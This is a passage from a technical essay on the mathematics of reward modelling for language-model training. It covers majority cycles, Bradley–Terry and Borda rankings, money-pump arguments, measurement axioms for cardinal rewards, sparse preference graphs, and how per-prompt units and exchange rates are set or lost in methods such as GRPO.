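But the factual tasks make it doubtful that the extra rankings are competing values. There is only one correct ranking of cities by population, yet the best description of OLMo 3 7B used the equivalent of almost five. The best description of Gemma 4 31B used only one. OLMo's additional rankings presumably reflect ignorance or inconsistent guesses. Chawla and colleagues also mention correlated errors as a possible explanation but don't pursue it. If similar items are easier to compare, as with the typo, comparisons based on a single ranking can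 violate the strong condition.

### When majorities form a cycle

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) applies the ranking theorem to groups. When no pair is tied, a reward can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, a chain of majority preferences that returns to its start. This holds whether or not the reward fits the Bradley–Terry formula.

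A developer only has to look for cycles of three, because any longer cycle contains three responses that form one. If the third response in the longer cycle beats the first, the first three form a cycle. If the first beats the third, the developer can leave out the second and still have a cycle. Repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle of three.

The probability of a cycle depends on where the rankings come from. If each labeller ranks three responses at random, the majority preferences of three labellers form a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. This rises only to about 8.8% as the number of labellers grows.

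The number of responses matters much more. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more labellers and random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as responses are added. (Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe the result as one about adding annotators, but it is about adding responses.) The probability rises because the responses can be divided into separate groups of three, and random rankings order each group independently. With three labellers, each group has a 17/18 chance of containing no cycle, so the chance that no group contains one is 17/18 raised to the power of the number of groups. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least about 16% with 9 responses and at least about 99.7% with 300.

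A cycle somewhere among 300 responses is a weak objection to a scalar reward, though. Under the same assumptions, any given triple has only a 5.6% chance of being cyclic, and a reward could match the majority preference on nearly all pairs.

Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to rankings in which some responses tend to come higher than others. They give each response a positive weight and build each labeller's ranking from the top, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. A random labeller then prefers one response to another with odds equal to the ratio of their weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, so a scalar reward fits the population's preferences exactly. If the weights differ and the set of responses is fixed, cycles disappear as the number of labellers grows. The theorem therefore applies to small panels, where cycles arise from sampling noise.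 It gives no reason to expect cycles in a large population's preferences, because those cycles would require lasting disagreements like the ones in Condorcet's example.

### Richer representations expose more cycles

A reward model can represent a cycle only if it can tell the responses apart. It converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from that list, so responses with the same embedding get the same reward. Dong and colleagues show that the loss above its lowest possible level splits exactly into two terms. The embedding loss measures how much information about preferences is lost because different responses have the same embedding. The agreement cost measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any scalar reward.

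In Condorcet's case, with three win rates of 2/3, the embedding determines whether the excess of 0.082 bits per comparison is embedding loss or agreement cost. Suppose a coarse embedding makes A and C look identical. B loses to A two thirds of the time and beats C two thirds of the time, so its average win rate against the two is 50%. Averaging hides the cycle, and equal rewards fit the averaged win rates perfectly, so the whole excess is embedding loss. A finer embedding that separates all three responses removes the embedding loss but reveals the cycle. The best rewards are still equal, and the same 0.082 bits become agreement cost.

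Dong and colleagues found this pattern in simulations and in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Richer embeddings had lower embedding loss but higher agreement cost. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate size, which they take as a reason not to make embeddings as rich as possible.

That advice needs a qualification. If a richer embedding keeps every distinction the coarser one made, a reward model can ignore the new distinctions and do as well as before, so the lowest achievable total error cannot rise. Any increase in the measured total must come from how the researchers built the embeddings or fitted the rewards. It is safer to conclude that as reward models get better at telling responses apart, cycles will make up a larger share of their remaining error, and that better embeddings won't remove the error that cycles cause.

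### Average win rates and majorities

Training produces a reward even when the majorities form a cycle or a ranking that the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the others. The result assumes that the developer knows the exact frequencies, compares all pairs equally often and can give each response any reward.

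At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, since otherwise a small change in its reward would improve the fit. A response with a higher reward has a higher average predicted win rate, so it must also have a higher average actual win rate.

This explains the reversal in Xing's earlier example, where A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%. The average win rates are 60% for A, 64% for B and 26% for C, so B gets the highest reward. Yet a majority prefers A to each alternative, which makes A what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Without C, A would come first. Adding a near copy of C would raise B's average to 72% and leave A's at 60%. The ranking of A and B depends on how many poor responses the developer happened to sample.

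Ranking by average win rate can be defended. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours broadly acceptable responses over those that divide people, though critics object that this can reward blandness. In Condorcet's case all three averages are 50%, so the responses get equal rewards, which Xiao and colleagues argue is right for such a symmetrical disagreement. But average win rate is the wrong rule for a developer who wants to respect majorities. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that Bradley–Terry and broad generalisations of it violate basic axioms of social choice.

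Xiao and colleagues reply that reward training often agrees with the majority in practice, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0% or 100%, so a response's average win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won. If one response has won all its comparisons, it gets the highest reward, and if the labels form a complete ranking, the reward reproduces it. Xiao and colleagues call this agreement "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels.

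The reply is weaker than it sounds, because one labeller's choice may differ from the majority's. With one random label per pair in Xing's example, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its own 35% of the time, and the labels form a cycle 24% of the time. The reward follows the labels, but they put A and B first almost equally often. A reward model also learns from similar responses to many prompts, which averages conflicting labels and can restore the Borda ranking.

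Developers could instead collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority verdict. Training then ranks responses by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule), which puts A first in the example. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already reduce labels to majority votes. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their version needs far more labels. Majority voting also treats a 51% majority like a 99% one, which discards choice frequencies that might have carried information about the gaps between rewards.

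### Must a rational labeller be transitive?

A defender of scalar rewards might concede all this and reply that labellers ought to have complete and transitive preferences, so a reward that corrects their lapses improves on the data. The usual argument is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described in 1955. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with C. She pays a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C, so she ends up with C again and has lost three cents.

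If she saw this coming, she could refuse to trade. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defends a version of the argument that works against people who plan ahead. Let A⁻ be A with a typo, and suppose she still prefers it to B. She can take A⁻ now or wait. If she waits, she can take B or wait again, and then choose between C and A. She knows that she would choose C over A at the end, so at the second step she would take B, which she prefers to C. Since she prefers A⁻ to B, she takes A⁻ at once. She ends up with the typo even though she could have had A by waiting.

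This argument assumes that she decides afresh at each step. If she could resolve at the start to wait for A and then keep to that plan, she would avoid the loss without giving up her cyclic preferences. The main dispute is whether it is rational to keep to the plan when, at the last step, she would rather have C. I think the pump still counts against cyclic preferences, because whichever of A, B and C she chooses, she prefers one of the others.

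The argument for completeness is weaker. It relies on the two swaps described earlier, which leave a labeller with a typo she could have avoided. But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. She can avoid the loss without filling the gap in her ranking by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. Defenders of completeness object that rational choice should depend only on the options still open, not on those she has given up. That is a substantial assumption, and someone who accepts incomplete preferences has little reason to grant it.

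Neither argument applies directly to pooled labels, where each person may be consistent. A group that traded by majority vote could lose money in the same way, but that is a reason to choose a better voting rule, and no labeller has made a mistake for the rule to correct. Even for one person, a successful money pump would show only that her preferences should change. Reversing any one preference in a cycle of three would produce a ranking, and the money pump gives no reason to reverse one rather than another. The Bradley–Terry fit chooses by average win rate, so the ranking can depend on which other responses are in the sample.

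## Sparse options: when the numbers are not unique

Completeness and transitivity are conditions on a labeller's preferences, but a cardinal scale also depends on which options she has to choose between. She may rank every response consistently and still leave the gaps between rewards undetermined, because there are too few responses to measure them against. An axiom that requires a rich enough set of options is called a structural condition.

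### Measuring with small gaps

Someone without a ruler can compare a table and a door by laying matchsticks end to end along each. If the table takes 30 matchsticks and the door takes 42, the table is about 30/42 as long as the door is high, and shorter matchsticks would give a closer estimate. Cardinal theorems do the same with gaps in preference. They take a small gap between two options, find equal gaps that lie end to end between two other options, and count them. This takes two assumptions:

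- Solvability: if one gap is larger than another, some option marks off the smaller gap inside the larger one. Other versions require an option exactly halfway between any two, or, in Debreu's theorem, one for every intermediate choice frequency.
- The Archimedean condition: enough copies of any gap, however small, add up to more than any other gap. No gap is infinitely large compared with another.

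If a parent refuses any chance of a lethal dose, however small, their preferences violate the Archimedean condition. But a finite set of responses always satisfies the condition, because any sequence of equal gaps between them must end.

Solvability is much more restrictive, because a finite set can satisfy it only if its members are evenly spaced. If two neighbouring responses were further apart than the closest pair, solvability would require another response between them, separated from one of them by the smaller gap, so they wouldn't be neighbours.

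Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, accept this and make even spacing an axiom. They use a finite set of outcomes because nobody can compare infinitely many alternatives. Utility then comes from counting steps, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary. To keep any taste for gambling out of the data, they exclude choices between a gamble and a sure thing. Comparing two adjacent gaps requires such a choice, so with four outcomes nothing fixes the size of the middle gap relative to the outer two, and they need at least five. An experimenter can adjust sums of money until the steps are even, but a labeller has to judge whatever the language model wrote.

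The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids this problem. Its outcomes can be few and unevenly spaced because gambles over them can use any probability. A developer can always describe a gamble with an 80% chance of the excellent response and a 20% chance of the bad one, even though there may be no response exactly as good as that gamble.

### Four responses with shrinking gaps

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and a labeller ranks four responses from A, the best, to D, the worst. The developer then asks more than usual. For every pair of gaps, the labeller says which is larger, and her answers put all six gaps in order. Two quite different sets of scores fit everything she said:

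| Gap, from largest to smallest | Scores 7, 3, 1, 0 | Scores 10, 2.1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | 7 | 10 |
| A to C | 6 | 9 |
| A to B | 4 | 7.9 |
| B to D | 3 | 2.1 |
| B to C | 2 | 1.1 |
| C to D | 1 | 1 |

Changing the zero and unit cannot turn one set into the other, because response B is 43% of the way up from D to A in the first set and 21% in the second. The difference would matter when choosing between a policy that always gives B and one that gives A a third of the time and D otherwise. Always giving B has the higher average score under the first set (3 against 2.3), but the mix does under the second (3.3 against 2.1).

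Once the ranking is known, her answers add only two facts. B is less than halfway up from D to A, and C is less than halfway up from D to B. The rest of the table follows from these facts, so B could be anywhere in the lower half of the scale.

Adding responses doesn't necessarily narrow B's possible range. The developer could add a hundred worse ones, placed so that the gap between any response and the next better one is larger than the whole range below it. The labeller could rank all the thousands of gaps between responses, and B could still be anywhere in the lower half. Responses in the right places do narrow it. If she judges one response to be exactly halfway between A and D, and another halfway between that one and D, then judging whether B is better or worse than the second one halves B's possible range.

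Judgements that two gaps are equal therefore constrain the scores far more than judgements that one gap is larger. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies when a finite set has enough equalities to fix all its gaps up to a choice of unit. Four responses have three neighbouring gaps, so two independent equalities are enough. If the labeller had judged the gap from A to B equal to the gap from B to D, and the gap from B to C equal to the gap from C to D, the scores would have to be 4, 2, 1 and 0, up to the choice of zero and unit.

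### Scott's theorem

In 1964 the logician Dana Scott found conditions for finite sets that require no extra options. Suppes, in *Measurement* (1972), explains their role. Each of the labeller's judgements about gaps becomes an inequality between differences of scores. In plain terms, Scott's main condition is that no selection of these inequalities may add up to a contradiction. Suppose she says that the gap from A to B is larger than the gap from C to D, but also that the gap from B to D is larger than the gap from A to C. Then

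(a − b) + (b − d) > (c − d) + (a − c),

where a, b, c and d are the scores. Both sides equal a − d, so no scores can fit.

This contradiction involves only four responses, but a larger set can contain longer contradictions whose parts all look consistent. A developer can check transitivity by looking at three responses at a time. For comparisons of gaps, Scott and Suppes had proved earlier that no finite list of such checks is enough for finite sets of every size.

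The labeller in the sky example passes every check, so the theorem guarantees that some scores fit her judgements. It doesn't guarantee that the scale is unique, and both columns of the table fit. Suppes mentioned research into conditions that would also guarantee uniqueness, but had no significant results to report. Scott's theorem also requires comparisons of gaps, which ordinary preference datasets don't contain.

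### Preference data as a graph

A dataset of comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two responses that a labeller has compared. Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking is possible only if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any dot to any other. Labellers normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so no line joins responses to different prompts. A dataset like InstructGPT's, with 33,000 prompts, therefore splits into at least 33,000 separate pieces.

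Many of these pieces are very small. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe the typical case as one in which each response appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of N items from random comparisons requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. Ignoring constants, that is about a million comparisons for 100,000 responses, while the typical dataset would have 50,000. By contrast, the Chatbot Arena data that Sun and colleagues cite has more than 1.7 million votes for 130 models. Bradley–Terry scores for chatbots are therefore based on far more data per item than rewards for responses, although the formula is the same.

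The gaps can be infinite even when the graph is connected. A response that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite reward, just as a lone label gives an infinite gap. Fang and colleagues cite the exact condition, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are finite and unique, up to the choice of zero point, if and only if, however the responses are split into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins leads from any response to any other.

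A consistent labeller never produces data that give finite gaps between rewards. If she ranks nine responses, the top response never loses to the other eight, the top two never lose to the other seven, and so on, so all eight gaps between neighbours are infinite at the best fit. With three responses and one label per pair, the gaps are infinite if the labels form a ranking, and all three rewards are equal if they form a cycle. So the labels for a single prompt produce a finite gap above zero only when they partly contradict one another, either because labellers reversed a verdict or because the wins form a cycle in which some responses win more often than others.

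### Where the fitted gaps come from

Trained reward models nevertheless output moderate numbers, partly because developers add a penalty on large values to the loss, which is called regularisation. Suppose two responses have been compared once, their rewards can be set independently, and the penalty is a constant times the sum of the squared rewards. For the same label, the reward gap that minimises the loss is 1.6 with a constant of 0.1, 3.4 with 0.01, and 5.2 with 0.001. If β is 1, policy training would multiply the odds of the winner by about 5, 29 or 190, respectively. A Bayesian prior, which Fang and colleagues list as another way to keep the estimates finite, has the same kind of effect.

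Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. In the same two-response case without a penalty, the gap under gradient descent eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about 0.7. With β = 1, doubling the reward training would double the policy's odds of giving the winner rather than the loser.

These procedures affect the relative sizes of gaps as well as their overall scale. For example, the true gaps between the four answers about the sky shrink sharply towards the bottom. A penalised Bradley–Terry model fitted to all six ordinary comparisons, with a constant of 0.1, gives gaps between neighbours of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.2. The penalty produces this nearly even spacing, and the result would be the same for any labeller with the same ranking.

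A neural network can behave in much the same way without an explicit rule for even spacing. In a toy experiment by Jan Kirchner, a small network learned from error-free comparisons between the items of a ranked list. Its loss fell almost to zero, and its scores rose by roughly the same amount from each item to the next. The comparisons contained no information about distances, so the spacing must have come from a built-in tendency of the network and its training, called an inductive bias. When some of the comparisons formed a loop, the scores near the loop bunched together, which fits the point that contradictions carry the information about finite gaps.

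Evenly spaced rewards are harmless if the true gaps are roughly equal, but rare comparisons can also cause large errors. Suppose labellers have compared two responses a thousand times, and a third response only once, in a comparison it won by luck. The unpenalised fit gives the third an infinitely high reward. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) attributes such failures to the standard loss, and gives an example with three options in which the trained policy settles on one whose true reward is zero. It proposes learning mainly from pairs with enough comparisons. This would leave little to learn from if almost every pair has only one label, unless the model can treat different pairs as instances of the same comparison.

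### Can similar texts fill in for missing options?

The best defence of the gaps between a reward model's scores is that one network scores every response, so a label on one pair changes the rewards of many others. The graph would fall into thousands of pieces only if each response's reward could be set independently. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, say that standard RLHF relies "entirely on the model's generalization between comparisons" to learn the strength of preferences.

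Suppose that across thousands of prompts, labellers prefer the answer with one fewer factual error 73% of the time. A network that has learned to recognise errors will set the reward gap at about 1 per error to match that rate. It can then assign a gap of 3 to a pair that differs by three errors, even if that pair has only one label, because it treats one-error differences from unrelated prompts as equal units and adds them.

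Sun and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this defence. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed embedding of the prompt and response, and that differences between labellers' biases follow the same logistic distribution for every pair. Under these assumptions, a suitable network that is trained well enough predicts the true preference probabilities more and more accurately as the number of comparisons grows, and so recovers the rewards up to a constant.

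The guarantee weakens quickly as the embedding gets longer. In a favourable case, where the probabilities have about two well-behaved derivatives, halving the bound on the error takes roughly 32 times as many comparisons if the embedding has 16 numbers, and 67 million times as many if it has 100. Language models use embeddings with thousands of numbers. The guarantee gives only an upper bound on the error, and real networks may learn much faster if the differences that matter to labellers involve few features, but somebody would have to establish that they do.

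The assumption about shared features can fail in ordinary cases. The network may represent an error in an answer about film trivia and one in an answer about a child's medicine in the same way. It would then give both the same penalty, somewhere between the correct penalties for the two. With enough labels on medical prompts, it could learn the distinction, provided that labellers notice the medical errors.

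The functional form matters most where there are no labels. If no labelled response has more than three errors, the data don't determine whether a tenth error should lower the score as much as the first. A network that adds up errors will penalise the two equally, while one whose score levels off will penalise the tenth less, although both networks fit the labels equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model's extrapolation beyond its labelled data as "learned rather than observed". This extrapolation matters more during policy training, which pushes the language model towards responses with unusually high rewards that may differ from anything in the labelled data.

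If both assumptions hold, generalisation can replace the missing comparisons, though the resulting gaps still measure discriminability, not value.

Sun and colleagues are less worried about the gaps. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since its purpose is to identify good ones, and they propose training ordinary classifiers to predict only the order. That is reasonable for best-of-n selection, but not for training with a KL penalty.

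They also see no inherent reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would join the pieces of the graph, though labellers would then have to judge whether a good poem is better than a good medical answer.

### Are there enough possible texts?

The labelled responses are a tiny sample of what a model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. A defender of cardinal rewards might say that the set of possible texts is approximately as rich as the theorems require, and that the sparse data are only a practical problem.

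Giving all these texts scores that respect their order is easy. *Construction of Numerical Functions*, a chapter of a standard work on measurement, presents a theorem that Georg Cantor proved in 1895. It covers any ranked set whose members can be listed one after another, as texts can even without a limit on length. The construction goes through the list in order, giving the first item a score of 0. It places each new best or worst item beyond the existing scores, and every other item midway between its two nearest neighbours among those already scored.

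The spacing then depends on the order of arrival. If the four answers about the sky arrive from worst to best, A, B, C and D get 3, 2, 1 and 0. If D arrives first, followed by A, B and C, the scores for A through D are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Adding more texts doesn't make the ratios between gaps converge, because a ranking offers, in the chapter's words, "no suitable notion of approximation". The ratios do converge if we count equal gaps and shrink the unit.

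The set of texts probably contains many small steps in value. A writer can make a story slightly worse by adding a clumsy phrase, and an answer about medicine can state any dose between the right one and a lethal one. But a large number of texts doesn't guarantee small steps everywhere. If someone asks whether a deadly mushroom is safe to eat, a writer can hedge the answer to any degree, but a particular reader will either eat the mushroom or not. The value of the answers to that reader may therefore jump at some point, with no text of intermediate value.

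Measurement by counting needs smaller and smaller units, and the labeller will stop noticing the differences long before the possible texts run out. Repeated labels can reveal preferences too slight to show in one judgement, but by Xing's bound the number of labels required rises steeply as the preference gets weaker. Davidson and Suppes made a similar point about infinite sets of options in 1956. Physicists can justify such idealisations because their measurements are so precise, but it was then "a very open question" whether anything comparable was possible for choice.

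A developer could still use the variety of texts by having a language model write new answers between A and D until the labeller said that one was exactly halfway, and then doing the same within each half. Each search would take several judgements and fix one point on the scale for one prompt. The labeller would also have to compare gaps between answers, which the usual two buttons don't let her do.

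## Prompts as states: trading one request against another

Suppose a developer knew a labeller's true utility scale for every prompt. Each scale would still have its own unit. The developer would know how much better one poem is than another, or one medical answer than another, but not whether improving the poem matters as much as improving the medical answer. Improving some answers can worsen others, so training needs a way to convert between the scales.

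### States, outcomes and acts

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a framework for choices of this kind in 1963. A state is one way the world might turn out, such as rain or sun. An outcome is something a person might receive, such as an umbrella or a hat. An act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state. One act might give an umbrella for certain if it rains, and an even chance of an umbrella or a hat if it is sunny.

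*von Neumann & Morgenstern Expected Utility* (2018), a set of university lecture notes, describes this as a horse race followed by a spin of a roulette wheel. The winning horse is the state, and the act assigns a wheel to each possible winner. Everyone agrees on the odds of the wheels, but people can disagree about each horse's chance of winning.

A person mixes two acts by mixing their lotteries state by state. This lets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to acts. If a person's preferences over acts satisfy them, there is a utility v(s, z) for each outcome z in each state s, and the person ranks acts by the sum, over all states and outcomes, of

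(probability that the act yields z in state s) × v(s, z).

The converse also holds, so preferences of this form always satisfy the axioms.

### A language model as an act

Whitfill and Slocum point out that a language model has the same structure as an act:

| Anscombe and Aumann | Language models |
|---|---|
| state | prompt |
| outcome | response |
| act | policy |
| lottery assigned to a state | distribution over responses to a prompt |

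The preferences in question are now preferences over whole models. Whitfill and Slocum prefer to read them as the developer's, which avoids the problem of combining different people's views. Their representation theorem says that the developer's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a reward r(x, y) such that the developer ranks models by

U(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) r(x, y).

In words, take the average reward of the model's responses to each prompt, then add up these averages over all prompts.

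A small example explains why the prompts simply add up. Model 0 gives mediocre answers to a medical question and a request for a poem. Model 1 improves only the medical answer, model 2 improves only the poem, and model 12 improves both. An even mix of models 0 and 12 gives the improved answer to each prompt half the time. So does an even mix of models 1 and 2, which makes the two mixes the same policy. The axioms make the utility of an even mix the average of the two models' utilities, so

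½U(0) + ½U(12) = ½U(1) + ½U(2).

This rearranges to U(12) − U(0) = [U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(0)]. The value of making both improvements is the sum of their separate values.

That conclusion can be wrong for a developer who cares about consistency. Suppose one user asks for a joke about one political party, and another asks for a joke about its rival. The developer is happy with a fair chatbot, which jokes about both parties or refuses both requests, but dislikes a biased one, which jokes about only one party. Independence then implies that an even mix of the two fair chatbots is better than an even mix of the two biased ones. But both mixes joke about each party half the time, so they are the same policy. No reward that scores one prompt at a time can express this preference.

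### One unit, many zeros

Whitfill and Slocum also prove how unique the reward is. Another reward r′ represents the same preferences over models if and only if

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a, which is the same for all prompts, and some number b(x) for each prompt. The zeros can differ because every model's probabilities add up to 1 on every prompt. Adding 50 to the reward of every poem therefore adds 50 to every model's total and leaves the ranking of models unchanged.

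The unit of reward has to be the same for all prompts. Suppose one model is better by 3 on the medical question, and another is better by 2 on the poem. The developer prefers the first. Doubling only the rewards for poems would make the second model better by 4 on the poem and reverse the ranking.

The formula has no separate term for how often users send each prompt. The reward includes both a prompt's frequency and its importance, and preferences over models alone can't separate the two. The lecture notes make the same point about horses. If utility can vary from state to state, any positive probabilities for the states fit a person's preferences, as long as the utilities change to compensate. This makes it hard for economists to infer a person's beliefs from her choices.

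Developers can count how often each prompt occurs. If the medical question makes up 1% of requests and the poem 10%, gaps of 3 and 2 in the formula mean that the better medical answer is worth 300 per request (3/0.01) and the better poem 20 (2/0.1). Policy training averages over a chosen set of prompts, so the mix of prompts in that set also affects the exchange rate. For example, doubling the number of poem requests in the set doubles the weight of poetry relative to the other prompts.

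### Why utility has to depend on the prompt

Economists usually add an axiom called state independence, which requires a person to rank lotteries the same way in every state that matters to her. It lets them use one utility function for all states and identify a single set of beliefs. In the lecture notes' example of a violation, someone would rather have an umbrella in the rain and a hat in the sun than have either item in all weather, so her ranking of the two items depends on the weather.

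With text, preferences over answers usually depend on the prompt. "Paris" is a good answer to a question about the capital of France and a bad one to a question about the capital of Italy. Whitfill and Slocum say that assuming the same preferences for every prompt is "not plausible", so they use the version of the theorem that doesn't assume state independence.

A developer could try to restore it by describing outcomes more abstractly, for example as "correct answer" and "wrong answer". People may well prefer correct answers on every prompt. But a single utility function over these outcomes would assign the same utility to a wrong date in film trivia and a wrong dose of medicine. A benchmark score that is the percentage of correct answers also weights all errors equally. This may be acceptable for a test of knowledge, but it is a poor guide to which errors a developer should fix first.

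### What the data leave open

The theorem gives a standard for judging data. The more a dataset reveals about preferences over models, the fewer changes to the reward it permits.

| What the developer knows | Changes to the reward that fit the data equally well |
|---|---|
| The ranking of responses to each prompt | Any increasing transformation, separately for each prompt |
| Preferences between lotteries over responses to each prompt | A separate unit a(x) and zero b(x) for each prompt |
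| Preferences between whole models | One unit a for all prompts, and a separate zero b(x) for each |

Ordinary labels provide at most the first row. Even if a labeller answered every possible lottery question about each prompt, the developer would get only to the second row. For a dataset like InstructGPT's, with 33,000 prompts, that would leave 33,000 units, one for each prompt. The developer could choose one unit freely but wouldn't know the exchange rates between it and the other 32,999.

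A choice between improving the response to one prompt and improving the response to another can show how much the two improvements are worth relative to each other. Suppose the developer must choose between a model that certainly improves the poem and one that has a 1% chance of improving the medical answer. If the developer is indifferent, the medical improvement is worth 100 times as much as the poetic one. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask labellers how much they would pay for each improvement, which measures improvements on all prompts in money.

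### Why no algorithm can fill the gap

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and Model B slightly improves the spelling and style of two other answers. In the labels, B has two wins and A has one. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is better, with a total of 100 to B's 0.4.

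Counting wins is a crude method, but no algorithm can always succeed, and the proof is short.

1. Suppose only two models are feasible, and they differ on only two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2.
2. Two developers agree about which responses are better on every prompt, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other cares more about prompt 2. They therefore prefer different models.
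3. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm that sees only labels has to choose the same model for both.
4. That model is the wrong one for one of the developers.

The proof also shows something stronger than the theorem states, that the algorithm would fail even with perfect cardinal data if every question concerned a single prompt. This is because the two developers can agree about every lottery over responses to each prompt and still disagree about the models. In the earlier example of a children's medicine, the labels left out how a middling answer compares with a gamble between an excellent and a bad one, but lottery questions could supply that information.

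However, the theorem shows only that no algorithm can be right for every possible developer. It doesn't establish how often ordinary training makes the wrong trade, or how much harm that does. Whitfill and Slocum do show that some kind of trade takes place. They followed 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with Direct Preference Optimization. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

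Some of those increases may be harmless. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed about roughly a quarter of pairs, so a model that learns what most labellers prefer should fit some individual labels worse. The loss also measures only how well the model fits a label, so it can rise without the model's answers getting worse.

### The zeros cancel in training, but the units don't

Suppose a developer replaces the reward r(x, y) with a(x) · r(x, y) + b(x). In training with a KL penalty, the best policy becomes proportional to

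π_ref(y | x) · exp(a(x) · r(x, y)/β) · exp(b(x)/β).

The last factor is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels, as Rafailov and colleagues proved. The multiplier a(x) remains and has the same effect as changing the penalty weight from β to β/a(x) on that prompt alone, so the policy moves further from the reference policy on prompts with a larger a(x).

Suppose a medical question and a request for a joke each have a better and a worse response, which the reference policy gives equally often. If the reward gap is 1 on both prompts and β is 1, training raises the probability of the better response to 73% on each, so each prompt accounts for half of the total KL divergence. If the medical gap should instead be ten times the joke gap, and the developer keeps the total KL divergence the same, the best policy gives the better medical answer 82% of the time and the better joke 54%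 of the time.

Some training methods set the reward's units separately for each prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. Any a(x) and b(x) cancel in this calculation. Even if a developer built the right exchange rates into the reward, this step would remove them.

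*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the effect as giving every prompt "unit variance". If the sampled responses to a prompt are almost equally good, the division magnifies the small differences between their rewards, including the noise. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and made little difference on maths problems with right and wrong answers.

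When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the exchange rate between prompts has an exact formula. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO weights a small improvement in the success rate on a prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model solves it. This weight is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by √(p(1 − p)) and so weights improvements equally on all prompts. Neither weight depends on what the prompt is about.

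*GOPO* (2026) goes further and trains on the ranks of the responses, because reward models learn mainly to put responses in order. Training therefore doesn't rely on gaps in reward that the labels don't support. But ranks have the same spread on every prompt, so they still imply an exchange rate between prompts, in which coming first among eight jokes counts as much as coming first among eight medical answers.

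### How Bradley–Terry sets the exchange rate

The Bradley–Terry model appears to solve the problem. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that if the model is correct, the data determine the reward except for a constant that can be added separately for each prompt. The theorem about preferences over models leaves the same constants undetermined, along with the unit shared by all prompts.

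The reward's units come from the noise in the labels. A reward gap of 1 means that labellers choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, whatever the prompt. This gives the right trade-off between prompts only if equally important differences between responses produce equally consistent choices on every prompt.

Suppose labellers are five times as sensitive to differences between poems as to differences between medical answers. A medical improvement worth 5 and a poetic improvement worth 1 would then both win 73% of the time, and the reward model would score the two improvements equally. The same problem arose for pairs of responses with Xing's attention multipliers, and it arises between prompts even if attention is constant within each one. Estimating a separate noise level for each prompt wouldn't help, because large differences judged carelessly can produce the same labels as small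 differences judged carefully.

Even with equal noise, reward gaps on different prompts may not be comparable if labellers differ in how much they care. Halpern and colleagues explain that groups with different average utilities can produce the same win rate, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out at large gaps. For example, suppose every labeller values the better of two jokes 1.1 more than the other, so it wins 75% of the time. Now suppose that on a question about living with diabetes, half the labellers have diabetes and value the better answer 10 more than the other, while the rest are indifferent. The better answer wins almost every time in the first group and half the time in the second, so it also wins about 75% of the time overall. The reward model gives both prompts a gap of 1.1, but the average labeller's gap on the diabetes question is 5.

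### Prompts as voters

Zhao and colleagues prove a worst-case bound, which is a stronger result because it quantifies the loss. The loss can grow with the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, which they call circuits, for answering queries. In this picture, post-training doesn't add new strategies and only changes which one the model uses for which query. The model first converts the query into an internal representation and then picks a strategy, possibly at random, based on that representation alone.

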